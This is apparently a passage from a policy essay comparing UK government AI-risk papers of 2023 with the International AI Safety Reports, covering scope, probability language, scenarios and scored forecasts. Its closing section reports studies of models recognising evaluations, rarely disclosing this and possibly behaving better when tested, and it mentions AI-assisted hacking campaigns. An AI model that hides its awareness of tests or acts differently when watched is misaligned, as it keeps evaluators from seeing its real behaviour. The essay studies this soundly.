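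The treatment of openly available models changed in a similar way. DSIT had explained that once developers release a model for anyone to download, other people can keep copying it and cheaply remove its safety features. It also saw benefits for research and innovation. The 2025 report has a separate section on these "open-weight" models at the end of the risk chapter, and the 2026 report moves the subject to risk management. The move makes sense because releasing a model is a decision that affects many risks and is not a harm in itself.

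The International AI Safety Report made human autonomy a separate risk category in 2026, partly because of the growth of "AI companions", chatbots that people use for emotional connection. Some of these apps have tens of millions of users, and studies disagree about their effects on loneliness. In 2023, DSIT had quoted a user of one such chatbot who was "happily retired from human relationships", but it discussed the case under loss of control, as a sign that AI might learn to manipulate people.

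The report also covers a wider subject, "general-purpose AI" rather than DSIT's "frontier AI". The interim report concentrated on systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, much as DSIT had. But Bengio and colleagues also include DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold 3, which researchers can adapt to several tasks in biology. DSIT had left such systems out as too narrow.

### The narrower scope of the 2026 report

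The 2026 report covers a wider range of systems than before, but a narrower range of risks. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It states that this leaves out bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The global AI divide also no longer has its own section, although the chapter on jobs discusses inequality between countries.

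Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report after "extensive consultation" because policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is thinnest, and because a narrower report can complement other work, including that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The first reason does not fully explain what Bengio's team kept and dropped. The 2025 report listed fraud, fake sexual images, unreliable answers, bias and privacy violations as well-established harms. The 2026 report still covers the first three. A better justification might be that fraud and fake images become more dangerous as models improve, while the connection between capability and bias is less clear. But energy use also grows with the computing power that more capable models need, and the 2026 report discusses electricity mainly as a possible limit on AI progress.

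The second reason resembles the British government's answer to critics of the Bletchley agenda, and it has the same weakness, since Bengio and colleagues have no authority over what the UN panel covers. The UN panel is separate from the report, though the UN has nominated a member of the report's advisory panel.

The change also does not fit well with the priorities of India, which hosted the summit where the 2026 report was due to appear. In one of the forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data "essential" for India and the Global South. Such access was a central subject of the section on the AI divide.

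### Government support

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated panel members for each of the first two editions, and the OECD also did so for the 2025 report. Ministers from countries that hosted the AI summits have written forewords: Britain and South Korea in 2024, Britain and France in 2025, and Britain and India in 2026. But every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

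The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce for the interim report and the 2025 report. The 2026 report names 29 of the same 30 countries but omits the United States, without explaining why. The omission is not evidence that the US government rejected the findings. Researchers from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the list of governments includes China and leaves out the country whose developers produced nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

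## How uncertainty was expressed and how the 2023 forecasts turned out

The October 2023 papers dealt with uncertainty in different ways. The main paper, by DSIT, reported where experts disagreed and usually didn't try to settle the matter. Annex A, by GO-Science, used scenarios. Annex B used a scale that ties words such as "unlikely" to percentages, so some of its forecasts can be scored. The International AI Safety Report also reports disagreement and has made some use of scenarios, but it has not adopted the scale.

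### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick so that readers don't have to guess what a word such as "likely" means. The UK government printed it with Annex B.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
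| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some judgements in Annex B do not use these terms. Officials wrote that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", but "could" fits almost any probability. They also thought criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware, which ranks it below other criminal uses of AI but gives no probability.

One sentence in Annex A also looks odd when read against the yardstick. GO-Science wrote that many experts considered an existential threat from future frontier AI "highly unlikely", which on the yardstick means 10–20%, an alarming figure for such a threat. Later in the annex, GO-Science described the same experts as seeing a "very low likelihood", which sounds more like a remote chance. Annex A does not include the yardstick, so GO-Science may have meant the words in their everyday sense. But the two annexes came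 out together, and anyone who had learned the scale from one could easily misread the other.

GO-Science's own position was that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat, which would be true whether the probability was 0.01% or 40%. Annex A is more informative about how the threat could arise, and the conditions it gives are close to those DSIT set out for a catastrophic loss of control.

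GO-Science warned that numerical forecasts depend on assumptions, often draw on a narrow group of experts, and frequently overestimate or underestimate technological progress. They can also miss the effects of people combining several AI systems, or of changes in laws and public attitudes. Yet some of the most useful passages in Annex A contain numbers, because they show how widely experts disagreed. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which human-level AI was judged 50% likely ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and some said it would never arrive.

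### Two sets of scenarios

To build its scenarios, GO-Science chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

GO-Science designed the five scenarios to give policymakers difficult conditions in which to test their plans, not to predict the future. It therefore assumed no new government intervention and left out largely benign futures, so the number of bad outcomes among the five does not indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

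The Government Office for Science revised the set in June 2026 with the Institute and DSIT. It made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty.

| 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 | Closest 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers build highly autonomous agents with few safeguards | Take-Off | Merged with "knife edge" |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems replace workers in some sectors | Transformation Economy | Many more firms adopt AI |
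| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems lead to widespread crime and misuse | Open Frontier | Slower progress, but more benefits from open models |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company releases what it calls AGI, and testers cannot be sure it is safe | Take-Off | The system has hidden goals and controls critical systems |
| AI disappoints | Errors and weak reasoning hold the technology back | Slow Burn | AI improves more slowly but is still very useful |
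| None | – | Augmented Growth | New: workers adapt and allies agree safety standards |

GO-Science's most significant revision was to raise the low end of its range for AI progress. In its 2023 scenario "AI disappoints", systems still struggled with complex reasoning and high-quality video in 2030. By 2026, GO-Science thought AI already surpassed experts in certain fields, and even its lowest capability score for 2030 described systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In its Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code.

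GO-Science said the likelihood of each scenario was outside the scope of its work. But it also forecast that AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint" and that capabilities "will continue to increase", and the new set of scenarios depends on these forecasts.

In 2023, GO-Science listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as the companies likely to build frontier models in the near future, with Amazon and Apple as possible newcomers. It did not name a Chinese developer. In the "Wild West" scenario, however, authoritarian states released some of the most advanced models. By 2026, GO-Science counted DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among the leading developers and described China as the leader in open-weight AI. The scenario was closer to the truth than the list, although five scenarios with this much detail were bound to get something right.

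### What the International AI Safety Report kept

Unlike the Declaration, the interim report by Bengio's team recorded disagreement, much as DSIT had done. Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The team attributed disagreement about the risks to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the dangers, and how well those measures would work. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore still disagree about the risks if one has more faith in governments.

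The interim International AI Safety Report gives numerical estimates for the inputs to AI. If trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest models published in 2023, and would use that compute 3 to 20 times as efficiently. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 120- to 2,000-fold increase in effective training compute. The executive summary has no comparable estimates for the risks that might follow.

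This is weak evidence that the main paper influenced the report's method, because a panel with members from 30 countries would probably have had to record its disagreements anyway. The absence of the yardstick is more informative, because Bengio's team adopted neither of two scales that were available to it. The British government, which hosted the secretariat, had used the scale in Annex B only months earlier, and the UN's climate panel has long used a similar one in its scientific assessments.

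The 2025 report introduced the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on a risk before the evidence is firm may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting may leave them unprepared for a sudden advance in AI. Bengio's team described ways to ease the dilemma, such as early warning systems, rules that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, and requirements that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

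The dilemma is real, but to decide which mistake to risk, a government needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how burdensome the precautions would be. Without one, it could use the dilemma to justify either choice. A government might reasonably accept a burdensome precaution against a 30% chance of disaster and reject the same precaution if the chance were one in a million.

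Bengio's team also had trouble keeping up with the technology. It stopped assessing evidence for the 2025 report in early December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them. The team later began publishing shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The updates get new evidence to policymakers sooner, but they do not make the risks easier to predict.

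The 2026 report's outlook to 2030 resembles GO-Science's work. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. GO-Science grouped its 2026 scenarios under almost the same three possibilities. The OECD also published a paper on AI trajectories to 2030 that year, which GO-Science listed among its sources. Because several organisations were considering similar possibilities, the resemblance is poor evidence that the 2026 report was modelled on Annex A.

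### The likelihood of losing control

The interim report reported "broad consensus" that the AI of 2024 could not cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed about how plausible a future loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

The 2025 report repeated the consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and described the disagreement among experts in more detail. Some thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the consequences could be severe. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but added that these systems were improving in relevant areas such as acting autonomously. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely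 loss of control was.

The description of current systems became more worrying, while the description of the probability of loss of control hardly changed. Readers cannot tell from this whether a typical expert's estimate rose from 1% to 2%, rose from 5% to 20% or stayed the same. They also cannot tell whether a handful of experts or nearly half of them think loss of control is likely. A minister dividing a budget between this and other threats would want to know both.

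Bengio's team could publish the range of its experts' estimates, as GO-Science did for AGI, and repeat the exercise for each edition. There are good reasons to be cautious about a single number, since nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate one, and a figure on the cover of an official report would look more reliable than it was. The team could also ask for forecasts of earlier warning signs, such as a model disabling its monitoring outside a test, because people could check those forecasts within a year or two.

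### Scoring Annex B

Annex B contains three forecasts that are specific enough to check, at least roughly:

- Generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".
- Open-source models were "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025.
- Generative AI would "almost certainly" help less sophisticated attackers do things they could not do before.

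The deadline for the UK government's central judgement, about amplified and new risks, is unclear. In the summary, the government gave it as "by 2025", which could mean before the year began, though a generous reader might allow the whole of 2025. In the body of the annex, the deadline is "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025.

The extra months matter for hacking because of a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Anthropic detected it in mid-September, after the 18 months were over but before the end of the year. It reported that AI had automated 80–90% of the work, and the Government Office for Science cited the case in its new scenarios. People still chose the targets and approved important steps, so the campaign is not an example of fully automated hacking by either deadline.

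AI did come close to fully automating computer hacking, and whether the forecast was right depends on what "fully" means. It could mean that AI can carry out a single attack from start to finish, which could be fairly easy against a badly protected website, or that AI can replace a skilled hacker in every kind of operation. The second reading fits "computer hacking" better, and on that reading the forecast was right. But officials who took comfort from it would have been poorly prepared for the events of September 2025. The interim International AI Safety Report was similarly reassuring in May 2024, finding no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks.

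The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts like this one. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Taking the middle of the "unlikely" band, 30%, the hacking forecast scores:

- (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if AI did not fully automate hacking
- (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it did

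A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 under either meaning of "fully". Annex B did better than that under the stricter meaning and much worse under the looser one.

The forecast about open models was right. According to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), closed models have consistently led, with an open-weight model of similar ability arriving about three months later. Three months may matter to companies racing each other, but GO-Science considered it "almost nothing" for adoption across society. The short lead also means that a criminal who wants a capable model without safeguards does not have to wait long.

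The forecast about less skilled attackers also looks right. In August 2025, Anthropic described a ransomware seller in Britain who appeared unable to build the essential parts of the malware without help from Claude. The espionage campaign is not evidence for this forecast, because the attackers were a state-sponsored group. The ransomware case shows that AI enabled somebody to do something new, but not how common this was. The forecast was also easy to fulfil, because with millions of people using chatbots, a few less skilled attackers were almost bound to succeed.

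The three forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.04, which is excellent, when each band is scored at its midpoint. If AI is judged to have fully automated hacking, the average rises to about 0.17, so the meaning of a single word changes the score more than fourfold. Three forecasts are also far too few to show whether things that British officials call "unlikely" happen about 30% of the time.

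### Models that recognise tests

In Annex A, the UK government suggested that future models might be able to tell testing from real use. It gave this concern no probability or date, but the concern has become important to the Institute's work. A model that behaved differently in the two situations could hide harmful traits from its developers. In the "knife edge" scenario, evaluators cannot tell whether their results reflect a system's real behaviour or whether it is concealing something because it has recognised the test.

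By 2026 the Institute was studying this directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether the models could distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that models were making this distinction more often.

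The Institute returned to the subject on 2 December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

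A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or behave differently as a result. Other measurements address those questions more directly. In the Institute's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who relied on the model's disclosures would have missed most cases.

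Anthropic tried to measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a specific choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. On the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had given little or no indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. If models behave better when they suspect a test, evaluations will make them look safer than they are.
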